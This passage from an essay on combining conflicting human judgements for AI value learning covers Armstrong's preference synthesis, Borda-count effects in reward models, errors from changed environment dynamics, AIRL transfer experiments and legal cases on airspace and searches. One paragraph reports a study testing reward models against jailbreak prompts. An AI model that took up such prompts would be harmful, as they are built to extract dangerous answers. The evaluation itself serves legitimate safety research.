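Armstrong's 2019 research agenda is the most complete attempt to take one person's conflicting judgements through all these steps. It starts from partial preferences, which exist in mental models where someone compares two or a few situations that differ in one respect. Someone who wishes they were rich, or who avoids an alley for fear of muggers, has a partial preference. These are much like narrow judgements, except that Armstrong looks for them in people's thinking, because behaviour alone doesn't determine what anyone prefers. He admits that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption that the facts don't force us to make.

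Only a few of a person's partial preferences are in their mind at any moment, so the program has to ask about the others. But asking a question can create a new preference. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", which may describe an odd situation but have to be short enough not to lead the person to an answer. Each preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Preferences about extreme situations get less weight, since the concepts people use to think about those situations may stop making sense.

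The program then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group into a full preference, which compares all possible worlds, but only on the group's subject. Fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. A preference for "natural" products is harder to extend, so Armstrong would use the qualities people associate with the word, such as being healthy or not polluting.

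The program then normalises the full preferences, weights them and adds them up. Armstrong doesn't think contradictions are a great obstacle, because few preferences are so opposed that no compromise exists. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. For preferences about what sort of person to be, which seem more fragile, he considers using a smooth version of the minimum instead of a sum.

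People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. If someone who enjoys gossip wishes they didn't, the enjoyment should count for less. Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher's wish for a simple result, and they can change how the program combines everything else. To avoid loops, Armstrong has each meta-preference refer only to those below it in an ordering. He has no solution for preferences that refer to themselves, such as the very common preference for rejecting any account of one's values that someone else imposes.

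The scheme does fix one defect of a plain average. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. The program would record happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from the relationship if they were wrong about its effects. It would presumably also steer Miriam away from a flu shot once the virus had died out, but it would have to learn from her mental model which belief her wish for the shot rests on. The scheme corrects only mistakes of fact, so a bigoted person's utility function would still be bigoted.

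Armstrong aims for an adequate result. He thinks searching for an elegant one could be dangerous, because it might sacrifice real preferences for tidiness. Many details of the method are arbitrary, but he hopes they won't matter much. For example, nearly everyone has a strong preference against killing everybody, and including it should pull any version of the synthesis away from that outcome. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the approach would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods.

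Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences into full ones. Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of alignment, objected that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People try to extend a preference like this by doing philosophy, and nobody knows how to program that. Armstrong answered that the difficulty belongs to a different step, working out what the symbols in a person's mental model refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning can't do this yet. This seems to concede most of the objection, because the program can't score a world full of strange new minds until someone solves the problem, whichever step it belongs to.

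Dai also worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences in those cases. That may be sensible, but it means the answer depends partly on the designer's own values.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, went further and argued that humans are clusters of atoms, which have preferences only according to some model that describes them that way. Once the designers have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, the AI has no separate "actual preferences" to check its result against. Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no consistent preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. But an approximation has to approximate something, and Armstrong himself says that his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering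 one.

Even if Steiner is right, researchers could run a weaker check by testing whether several versions of the synthesis give similar results, as they should if the arbitrary details don't matter much. Different results would be a clear warning that those details matter, though even consistent results wouldn't rule out a shared error in Armstrong's assumption about what counts as a preference.

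### Agreement at higher levels of abstraction

Thane Ruthenis conjectures, in an essay listed under the AI Alignment Forum's *Utopia* tag, that conflicts shrink as values become more abstract, which would leave fewer to resolve. Someone who loves pizza and hates seafood disagrees with someone who has the opposite tastes, but both want tasty food. Ruthenis argues that abstract descriptions of the world contain fewer variables than detailed ones, so many different concrete preferences correspond to the same abstract preference. At the highest level, most people's values might converge on something like human flourishing. Ruthenis calls this a hypothesis and says the argument about variables gives it only slight support.

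Suppose the world has six detailed states, with a, b and c grouped as "good food" and d, e and f as "bad food". One person ranks a first and c third, and another ranks c first and a third, but both put d, e and f at the bottom. They agree completely about the two groups even though they disagree about the detailed states. Ruthenis concludes that both would be happy enough with any state in the "good food" group.

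A commenter objected that people don't act on abstractions. Someone still has to choose between a, b and c, and then the conflict returns. Suppose a is the ideal world for a human, c is the ideal world for a flatworm, and d, e and f are bad for both. The human would not be happy enough with c. Different people might also draw the groups differently, and so mean different things by "good". Ruthenis replied that the useful ways of grouping things are facts about the world, so people with different values should discover the same ones.

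The objection seems stronger where a system has to act. Almost everyone can agree that the plot should go to whatever helps the town flourish, but the council would still have to choose between the clinic and the playground. Abstraction may help more with finding compromises, as when two people who care about tasty food agree that each can order their own. Ruthenis also worries that people have meta-preferences about how to translate their values from one level of abstraction to another, and that simulating a person's mind may be the only way to find out the result.

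### How reward models combine judgements

Developers who train a reward model on human choices also combine conflicting judgements, usually without choosing a method for it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which method they are using. The standard technique gives each option a utility $u$ and assumes that people choose $a$ over $b$ with probability

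$$p(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

The program adjusts the utilities until they fit the choices as well as possible. But those choices may depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences them but isn't in the data, such as who was choosing, what instructions they had or what day it was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs of options, the fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option, and is named after an old voting rule that gives the same ranking.

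The Borda count can differ sharply from average utility. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose reading about it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the rest. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

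Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across the hidden contexts. The technique in effect converts each context's scores into percentiles and weights each context by its share of the data, though nobody deliberately chose that scale or those weights. This limits the influence any group can gain by having extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant but might protect against fanatics. The ranking matches average utility if hidden context shifts the scores of all the options in the same random way. However, no method that receives only comparisons can recover average utility in every case, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares.

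Siththaranjan and colleagues found this effect in a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both.

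Their remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people in different hidden contexts would disagree, and a cautious system can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. The best version cut the rate to 13.4%. It correctly predicted which answer raters found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This caution makes sense when one of the conflicting considerations is a safety rule. It would help the council less, because every use of the plot except the car park is good by one standard and poor by the other.

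Under the Borda count, an option nobody chooses can also decide which of the others wins. Suppose people compare ways of getting to work, and the data don't record how far away they live. The 60% who live nearby rank cycling first, then the train, then the bus. The 40% who live further out rank the train first, then the bus, then cycling. Cycling wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The train wins 40% of its comparisons with cycling and all of its comparisons with the bus, an average of 70%, so the train wins even though a majority prefers cycling to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other head-to-head, and that this is a known defect which reward models inherit. The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone who lived nearby claimed to prefer the bus to the train,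 the train's average would fall to 40% and cycling would win.

Without the bus, cycling beats the train by 60% to 40%. So if the town closed its bus line and a developer trained a new reward model on the two remaining options, cycling and the train would swap places in the ranking, even though nobody had changed their mind about either.

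## How a judgement comes to depend on its environment

The closed bus line changed a ranking because of how the Borda count combines comparisons. But a change in the world can also make one person's judgement outdated before anyone combines it with other people's. Miriam's flu shot, for example, would be worthless if the virus died out. An average of many such judgements keeps their assumptions about the effects of actions.

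For a fixed way of acting, the value equation for all states at once is

$$V = R + \gamma P V.$$

Here $V$ lists the value of each state and $R$ lists its reward. $P$ is a table of probabilities, in which the row for a state gives the chance of moving from it to each next state, so it combines the dynamics with the person's way of acting. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Moving $\gamma PV$ to the left gives $(I - \gamma P)V = R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (the table that leaves any list unchanged), and therefore

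$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R = R + \gamma P R + \gamma^2 P^2 R + \dots$$

The first term of the sum is the reward now, the second is the expected reward one step later, and so on. $P$ appears in every term except the first.

Suppose $n$ people live in the same environment and act in the same way, but have different rewards $R_i$. The average of their value functions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R_i = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} \bar{R},$$

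where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. If each person's reward function is a noisy copy of some true one, averaging brings $\bar{R}$ closer to the truth. But it does nothing to $P$. When a new technology changes $P$ to $P'$, the averaged function is wrong by

$$E = \left[(I - \gamma P')^{-1} - (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\right] \bar{R}.$$

All the functions share this error, so averaging them doesn't reduce it, however large $n$ is.

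Its size depends on the kind of change. If $\bar{V}$ is the old average value function, some algebra gives

$$E = \gamma (I - \gamma P')^{-1} (P' - P)\bar{V}.$$

A change in the dynamics therefore matters only if it moves probability between states that people value differently. Replacing cheques with bank cards makes little difference if the same people end up with the same goods. A defender of averaging can fairly say that many changes are like this, but small changes add up when they happen at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a technology that makes the next state worth 1 unit less on average, whatever the current state, lowers every value by 19 units.

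The $P$ in someone's judgement is also only what they believe about their environment. Drivers misjudged leaded petrol without any change in the world, because their $P$ left out the harm to children. People's mistakes about $P$ also don't cancel as neatly as their mistakes about $R$. Suppose a boiler has a 20% chance of failing each year, so it should last five years on average. One person believes the chance is 10% and expects ten years, while another believes it is 30% and expects 3.3 years. Their beliefs average to the true 20%, but their expectations average 6.7 years instead of five.

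All this assumes a fixed way of acting. People usually adapt what they do to what they want, so the value of a state is the most they can get from it under any policy $\pi$:

$$V^*(R) = \max_\pi (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

This is the highest of many straight-line functions of the reward, which makes it convex, and so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V^*(R_i) \ge V^*(\bar{R}).$$

For example, two friends are planning a holiday together. One would get 10 from the coast and nothing from the mountains, and the other would get the reverse. Each values the holiday at 10 because they assume they will go to the place they prefer, so the average value is 10. But whichever place they choose, their average reward is only 5. The average of optimal values overstates what one shared plan can achieve, unless some plan is best for everyone. Adding more people with the same conflict doesn't close the gap.

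### Turtles and street lamps

Armstrong mentions baby turtles in a short account of how evolution might have produced creatures with preferences, which he offers as inspiration and not as accurate history. Hatchlings head for the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land, but artificial lighting now leads them astray. In his account, they follow a rule about what to do and have no goal.

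The following numbers are invented. Suppose reaching the sea is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. On an unlit beach, a turtle that heads for the light reaches the sea 90% of the time, and one that heads away from it does so 10% of the time, so the correct scores for the two directions are 0.9 and 0.1. When the town puts street lamps behind the beach, the percentages swap, and so do the correct scores.

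Each turtle has its own copy of the old scores, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. A single turtle heads for the light about 87% of the time. If a thousand turtles averaged their scores, they would almost always head for it. Before the lamps, averaging would raise a turtle's chance of reaching the sea from 80% to 90%. After the lamps, it would lower the chance from 20% to 10%, because the random errors had been sending some turtles towards the sea.

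A turtle that knew the sea was the goal and also knew about the lamps would head away from the light. If it knew only the goal, it would go on using the old probabilities, and if it knew only about the lamps, it would have no reason to prefer one direction to another.

### Whether human values work like this

The derivation is a problem for the proposal only if people's judgements resemble $V$. Sotala suggests that they do. He hypothesises that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. The concepts carry affect, a good or bad feeling, which encodes at least part of the brain's value function. If so, someone's unease about an alley reflects a prediction of what tends to happen there.

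Sotala cites evidence that feelings guide choices, including a survey in which American adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. He also cites evidence that feelings spread from one situation to another, much as a bad state lowers the value of the states that lead to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about situations where a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever might lead to those situations.

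The environment may affect people's categories as well as their scores. When playing Space Invaders, an agent DeepMind built in 2015 represented screens of similar value close together even when they looked different, and kept similar-looking screens apart when their values differed. Sotala expects human concepts to form in a similar way. If so, people may treat two situations as alike because they used to lead to similar results. If the results later differed, averaging people's scores would not separate the two situations.

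Sotala acknowledges several weaknesses in his hypothesis. It isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. Animals can want something without liking it, and he focuses on liking because of an intuition he calls preliminary. His account leaves out much deliberate moral reasoning, and it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements. The brain may have several learning systems instead of one. Most of the evidence shows only that feelings resemble a value function, and simpler kinds of association might also produce that resemblance.

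The most direct evidence may be a study of children that Sotala cites for a different purpose. A child points to one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will receive the treats on the tray they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats anyway. Pointing at something is normally a good way to get it, and the children seem to have kept valuing it even though they understood the new rule. However, the task measures self-control, so they may have failed to suppress a habit.

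If Sotala is right, the objection applies directly to human judgements, because averaging them amounts to averaging value functions. If people also have ends that don't depend on $P$, it applies only in part, since a judgement about such an end reflects $R$ and stays correct when the dynamics change. His account includes both kinds of value. Instrumental values lose their appeal when they stop leading to reward, but intrinsic values keep it even if the original source of reward has gone. Suppose someone enjoys a train ride because it used to take them to their grandmother's house. After she moves, they may lose interest in the ride or go on enjoying it for itself. In the second case the enjoyment came from the old environment, but it would be odd to call it a mistake. Anyone averaging the judgements would need to know which case applied, and a table of scores doesn't include that information.

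People can also change their judgements. Rats normally dislike intensely salty food, but when they are short of salt they want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. So brains can revise some values without new experience, and Sotala describes the human value function as constantly updating. This helps a living person more than it helps a stored average of their past judgements. Even a living person's values may not adapt quickly to a new environment, though. Salt shortage is presumably an old problem for rats, whereas turtles have had very little time to adapt to street lamps.

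### Why behaviour doesn't separate reward from environment

Someone who knew $P$ and everyone's values for every state could correct the average by calculating $\bar{R} = (I - \gamma P)\bar{V}$ and then using $P'$ to work out the new values. But $P$ represents what the judges believed about their environment and how they expected to act in it, which nobody has written down. Often the only evidence is behaviour, which shows what people chose but not how they scored every state.

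Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how much this leaves open. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use their result to explain why learned rewards can fail in new environments. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number (its potential), and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

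$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. The best policy stays the same whatever $\Phi$ is, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so every path from the same starting point gains or loses the same total. No other kind of change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

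Suppose someone walks to work and cares only about the scenery. The park is worth 3 and the high street is worth 1. The park has a potential of −5, the high street has a potential of 4, and home and work each have a potential of 0. There is no discount.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the house, to the park | 3 | −2 |
| Park to work | 0 | 5 |
| Right out of the house, to the high street | 1 | 5 |
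| High street to work | 0 | −4 |

Both columns give the park route a total of 3 and the high street route a total of 1, so a program that watches the walker can't determine which column is correct. Suppose the program stores the shaped rewards as scores for actions, including 5 for turning right out of the house. The town then builds a tunnel, and turning right now leads straight to work with no scenery. The tunnel is really worth 0, but the program recommends it because its stored score is 5, compared with 3 for the park.

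Averaging many learned rewards would remove the shaping if the potentials varied at random around zero. But a learning method can favour the same potential every time. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their method, trained to perfection, learns each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the value of the current state. When each action has only one possible result, the advantage equals the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential, so each action gets immediate credit for what usually follows from it. This shaping can speed up learning in the original environment, but it builds that environment's dynamics into the reward. People who lived under the same dynamics would share much of this shaping, and averaging would not remove the shared part.

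More observations of the same environment don't help. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this limit using the curvature of the optimal value, the same property that produced the gap between 10 and 5 in the holiday example. They assume an expert who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The curvature measures how strongly the expert's policy responds to a small change in the reward. Where it is zero, no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can reveal the change, though demonstrations under different dynamics may. The curvature is zero for shaping and for any change to the reward of a state that the expert can't reach. Unreachable states are especially relevant to technology because a new machine often lets people reach states they couldn't reach before.

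### Learned rewards in altered environments

Fu and colleagues designed a method to keep shaping out of the learned reward. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one network learns to tell an expert's moves from a learner's, and the learner practises until the network can no longer do so. The network scores each move with

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is supposed to capture the reward and $h$ the shaping. The crucial restriction is that $g$ depends only on the current state. A potential could hide in $g$ only if its expected effect were the same whichever action the agent took next. In a sufficiently connected environment, they argue, only a constant potential meets this condition, and a constant makes no difference to behaviour. The learned reward then matches the true reward up to a constant, provided the true reward also depends only on the state.

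That proviso is a strong assumption about human values. People often care how a result came about, for instance whether somebody lied to achieve it. A reward that depends on states alone can reflect this only if the state description includes the relevant history.

Fu and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal, and the researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the right side. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. In both cases AIRL learned a reward from an expert in the original environment and trained a new policy on that reward in the altered one. For comparison, the researchers also transferred a policy that a program called GAIL had learned by imitating the expert. The scores below are five-run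 averages of the true reward, which none of the learning methods had access to. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Transferred GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The reward for states and actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown it, though it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The GAIL policy had been nearly optimal for the undamaged ant but failed to move the damaged one forward. Restricting the reward to states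 isn't enough by itself. An earlier method that learned from whole paths scored −41.8 in the maze even with a state-only reward, and it had also done badly in most of the tests where nothing changed.

When the environment stayed the same, the state-only reward was often the worse of the two. On standard tasks, it scored 892 with a simulated running "half-cheetah" and 1,089 with a simulated ant, while the reward on states and actions scored 1,840 and 1,239. A researcher who chose between the rewards by these results would have picked the kind that failed in the altered environments. Rewards are usually evaluated in the environment where a program learned them, which Fu, Luo and Levine compare to testing on the training set on the project's web page. Asking people whether an averaged value function matches their present judgements has the same weakness.

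Later results were mixed. Qureshi (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported that a related technique outperformed earlier methods, including in environments with different dynamics or structure. But several other teams found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the trouble to some of those teams' switch to soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that learns from fewer trials and gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues show that the bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the agent's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics.

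They repeated the maze and ant tests, and added more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards learned with PPO, which they used without the bonus, transferred well in all five tests when SAC trained the new policy. The results were close to those from the true reward. Yet SAC had been better than PPO at imitating experts in the original environments. These results support the original finding, although the tests cover only two kinds of simulation with five runs each. They also show that old dynamics can easily get back into a reward, even when researchers try to remove them.

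The theory is less secure than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example that meets Fu and colleagues' condition on how connected the environment must be, but where the learned reward can still differ from the true one by more than a constant. They propose a different condition, that the matrix $P - I$ has rank one less than the number of states, and acknowledge that nobody can check it in practice because the real dynamics are unknown. Their argument also seems to have a gap, because it averages over the expert's actions and so discards the comparison between actions that ruled out shaping. Since $I - \gamma P$ is invertible whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, some potential can then account for any difference between the learned reward and the true one.

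The environments in these tests changed far less than a society can when it adopts a new technology. *What is narrow value learning?* describes AIRL as aiming at only a relatively small amount of generalisation. The agent could also practise in the altered maze, so it learned the new dynamics by trial and error while the goal stayed the same. A system advising on a technology that nobody has used yet would have to predict the new dynamics, and if its prediction were wrong, it would give bad advice even if it had recovered the reward perfectly.

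## What technological change does to settled judgements

In the maze and ant tests, the goal stayed the same and the researchers could write it down. Neither is usually true when a new technology reaches a society. A settled judgement can then fail because a rule stops serving its purpose, because it is no longer clear how a concept in the rule applies, or because people come to want different things. Knowing more about the technology will not always help, so it matters which of these has happened.

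### A rule that outlived its purpose

Under an old common law doctrine, whoever owned a piece of land also owned the space above it, out to the edge of the universe. This did little harm while the only things above most people's land were roofs, branches and wires. Aircraft made the doctrine absurd because, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *United States v. Causby* (1946), it would have let landowners bring countless trespass suits over every transcontinental flight.

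The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. From May 1942, military aircraft, including four-engined bombers, used the airport. The approach to one runway passed 83 feet above the farm and 18 feet above its tallest tree. The noise and the glare of the landing lights kept the family awake. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in a day. After losing about 150, the family gave up the business.

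The government argued that Congress had opened the navigable airspace to the public, and that landowners don't own air they haven't built in. The Court agreed that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", but still held that the government had taken part of the Causbys' property and owed them compensation. It reasoned that nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence without controlling the air just above the ground, so a landowner owns at least as much of that air as they can use in connection with the land. Flights take some of that property if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the use of the land. The public airspace began at the minimum safe altitude for flight, which was at least 300 feet, and the bombers flew well below that.

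The Court sent the case back because nobody had established exactly what right the government had taken. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Court of Claims decided it was the right to fly between 83 and 365 feet, the latter being 300 feet above the tallest tree. Air & Space's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* reports that the court awarded the family $1,435 plus interest, including $375 for the chickens. The judges added that the problem would have been different if a taller building on the site had been a realistic prospect, so the limit depended on what someone might do with the land.

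Sotala uses this history to criticise models that record what people prefer but not why. A model that had stored only "ownership extends indefinitely upwards" couldn't have worked out that limiting the height would do landowners little harm and make air travel possible. Sotala doesn't mention the compensation, though it strengthens his argument. A model would have needed the reason for the rule to distinguish flights at 83 feet from flights at 10,000 feet, because keeping the rule would have forbidden both and deleting it would have allowed both.

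Averaging would not have supplied that reason. Before aircraft, someone could have combined a thousand judgements about overhanging roofs, branches and wires, and "as high as the universe" and "as high as the owner can use" would have fitted them equally well, because the two rules differ only at heights that almost nobody could then reach. In the formal terms used earlier, aircraft changed the dynamics but not the reward.

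Knowing the purpose didn't settle everything. Justice Black agreed that landowners couldn't own the sky as they own the soil, but he dissented on compensation. He thought noise from aircraft was no more a taking of property than noise from cars on a highway, and that Congress, with the help of experts, should adjust people's rights as aviation grew. A lower court judge had pointed out that farmers' chickens also had to get used to tractors. The judges disagreed partly about what would happen and partly about who should bear the cost of a technology that benefits nearly everyone.

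### A concept that no longer settles the case

The telephone created a similar problem for American law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, bans unreasonable searches and was aimed mainly at officers who trespassed on someone's property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the government had tapped telephones without a warrant and without entering the defendants' homes. Chief Justice Taft concluded that there had been no trespass and therefore no search. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the law had been concerned with trespass only because trespass used to be the effective way to invade someone's privacy.

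The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls Brandeis's method translation. In *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, Lessig (1996) explains that a translator has to change the word to keep the meaning, saying "danke" in Germany and "merci" in France. In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) illustrates the method with invented numbers. In his example, a ban on trespass protected 90% of private life in 1791, but only 50% once people were discussing intimate matters by telephone. Taft kept the rule's scope the same and let the protection fall to 50%, while Brandeis wanted to widen the scope to keep the protection at 90%. Both could claim to be faithful to the original, but each had to change either the scope or the protection.

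The Court adopted Brandeis's approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. Since then, courts have asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lessig considers such translations fairly easy, because the framers clearly chose to protect privacy and it is obvious how the telephone weakened that protection. To that extent, the wiretapping cases resemble the Causbys' case.

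Phones that record their owners' movements have been harder for courts to deal with. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) summarises *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) as holding that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of someone's location data from a phone company. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, six of the nine justices extended this to a few hours of data held by Google. Police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union had used a geofence warrant, which demands data about phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that prosecutors argued Chatrie had no expectation of privacy because he had opted into Google's location history. It also reports that one federal appeals court had upheld his conviction in a fractured ruling, while another had held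 in a separate case that the Constitution forbids all such warrants. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether this search was reasonable.

In these disputes, the judges disagreed mainly about what "search" and "reasonable" should mean for a kind of record that didn't exist when people formed those concepts, and less about what the phones had recorded. The National Constitution Center's *The Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age* describes this whole area of law as a muddle. The test from *Katz* also relies on people's expectations, which depend on the technology they are used to, so it might protect much less if everyone came to expect constant tracking.

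In some cases, Lessig thinks, translation gives no answer. He imagines that the FBI releases a program that copies itself onto people's computers, looks for illegal copies of software, reports any it finds and otherwise deletes itself without a trace. The program searches everybody without grounds for suspicion, which the framers of the Fourth Amendment would have condemned, but it doesn't disturb innocent people as officers ransacking a house would. In 1791 a search without suspicion nearly always burdened innocent people, so nobody had to decide whether the real objection was to the lack of suspicion or to the burden. Lessig calls this a latent ambiguity. He finds another in the right of defendants to confront the witnesses against them. Two people in a courtroom can see each other, but video lets one see the other without being seen. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that confrontation in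 one direction can be enough. Lessig likes the result but can't trace it to anything the framers decided.

A small model shows why more old cases don't help. Suppose a program scores how much an event resembles a search by

$$\text{score} = a\,t + b\,p,$$

where $t$ is 1 if there was a trespass, $p$ is 1 if there was an invasion of privacy, and both are otherwise 0. If the two always occurred together in the old cases, and people scored those cases at 1, the data show that $a + b = 1$ and nothing more. A wiretap has $t = 0$ and $p = 1$, so its score is $b$. That is 0 for Taft and 1 for Brandeis, and both fit the old cases perfectly. Averaging a thousand functions gives a better estimate of the sum, but it doesn't show how to divide it. A program designed to prefer small weights would set both to 0.5 and treat a wiretap as half a search, which neither judge believed.

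Philosophers of technology call this problem conceptual disruption. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguishes gaps, where no concept fits the new thing, from overlaps, where several fit and people are unsure which to use. In a third kind, misalignment, a concept seems to apply easily but leads to results that people reject on reflection. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in *Introduction*, give the example of the mechanical ventilator, which kept the hearts of some patients beating even though they showed no brain activity. Doctors had rarely needed to decide whether the heart or the brain mattered for being alive, because both had usually stopped at about the same time. A medical committee considered several options and their implications for organ transplants, then proposed a new concept, brain death.

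Technology disrupts some cultures' concepts more than others'. Hopster notes that legal rights for rivers depart from traditional Western ideas of a legal person but would hardly disturb Māori thinking. This is a reason to collect judgements widely, since some people may already have a concept that others lack. But collecting them wouldn't show which concept to adopt, and an average of the two concepts might make no sense in either culture.

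### Ends that change

The contraceptive pill is the most familiar example of people coming to want different things, and a standard case in the literature on technomoral change. Tsjalling Swierstra and other philosophers use that term for how technology and morality change together. According to van de Poel and colleagues, the pill gave women a real choice about whether and when to have children, and sex became increasingly separate from reproduction. Long periods of study became more practical. The proportion of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women gained access to the pill, and people married later whether or not they used it.

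These are changes in behaviour, and people can behave differently without changing their ends. A mother in 1955 might tell her daughter not to sleep with her boyfriend because she could get pregnant. When the pill arrives, the mother can drop the advice and still care about the same things. Her ends have changed only if, say, she used to see a career as something for a woman to fall back on and now sees it as part of a good life. Even then, she may have wanted a career all along and stopped thinking about it because it was out of reach.

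John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have proposed several ways technology can change morality, including adding options, changing the burden of a decision and shifting the balance of power in a relationship. All three plausibly apply to the pill, since a woman who controls whether she conceives can refuse or demand things that she couldn't before. But that plausibility isn't evidence that any of them happened or had much effect.

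The timing is weak evidence by itself, because the women's movement, wider access to universities and legal abortion arrived in the same period. Economists get better evidence by comparing women of the same age in different American states, which gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz did this in 2002 and found that earlier access went with later marriage and more women in professional careers. Caitlin Myers re-examined the question in 2017 and concluded that access to legal abortion, not the pill, had allowed large numbers of young women to delay marriage and motherhood, though she still thought the pill had contributed to the change in sexual behaviour. There is good evidence that control over reproduction changed women's lives, but none of this work directly measures what people valued, and the evidence that the pill changed anyone's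 ultimate aims is much weaker than its popularity as an example suggests.

Van de Poel and colleagues write that the pill acted alongside other social factors, and that societies make many choices between the invention of a technology and its effects. Hopster adds that the direction of causation can be hard to determine because technologies are part of larger social systems. He also notes that contact between cultures can disrupt concepts without any new technology.

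A change in people's ends is sometimes easier to see in the law, where the words stay the same while people's reading of them changes. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, promises every person the equal protection of the laws. Lessig (2016) recalls that its opponents warned that, as written, it would transform the rights of women, and that its supporters called this absurd. When the Supreme Court did apply it to women much later, not doing so had become unthinkable. Both sides in the original debate seem to have taken women's inferior legal position for granted, so averaging their opinions would have produced the same view with high confidence. Some of that confidence came from false beliefs about what women could do, which better information might have corrected. But someone could know all about women's abilities and still believe that a wife should obey her husband.

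When technology changes what people value, it becomes unclear whether the old average of their judgements is wrong. The average may accurately record what people valued at the time, but collecting more judgements from that period wouldn't show whether it should still guide decisions.

### Intuitions about unfamiliar problems

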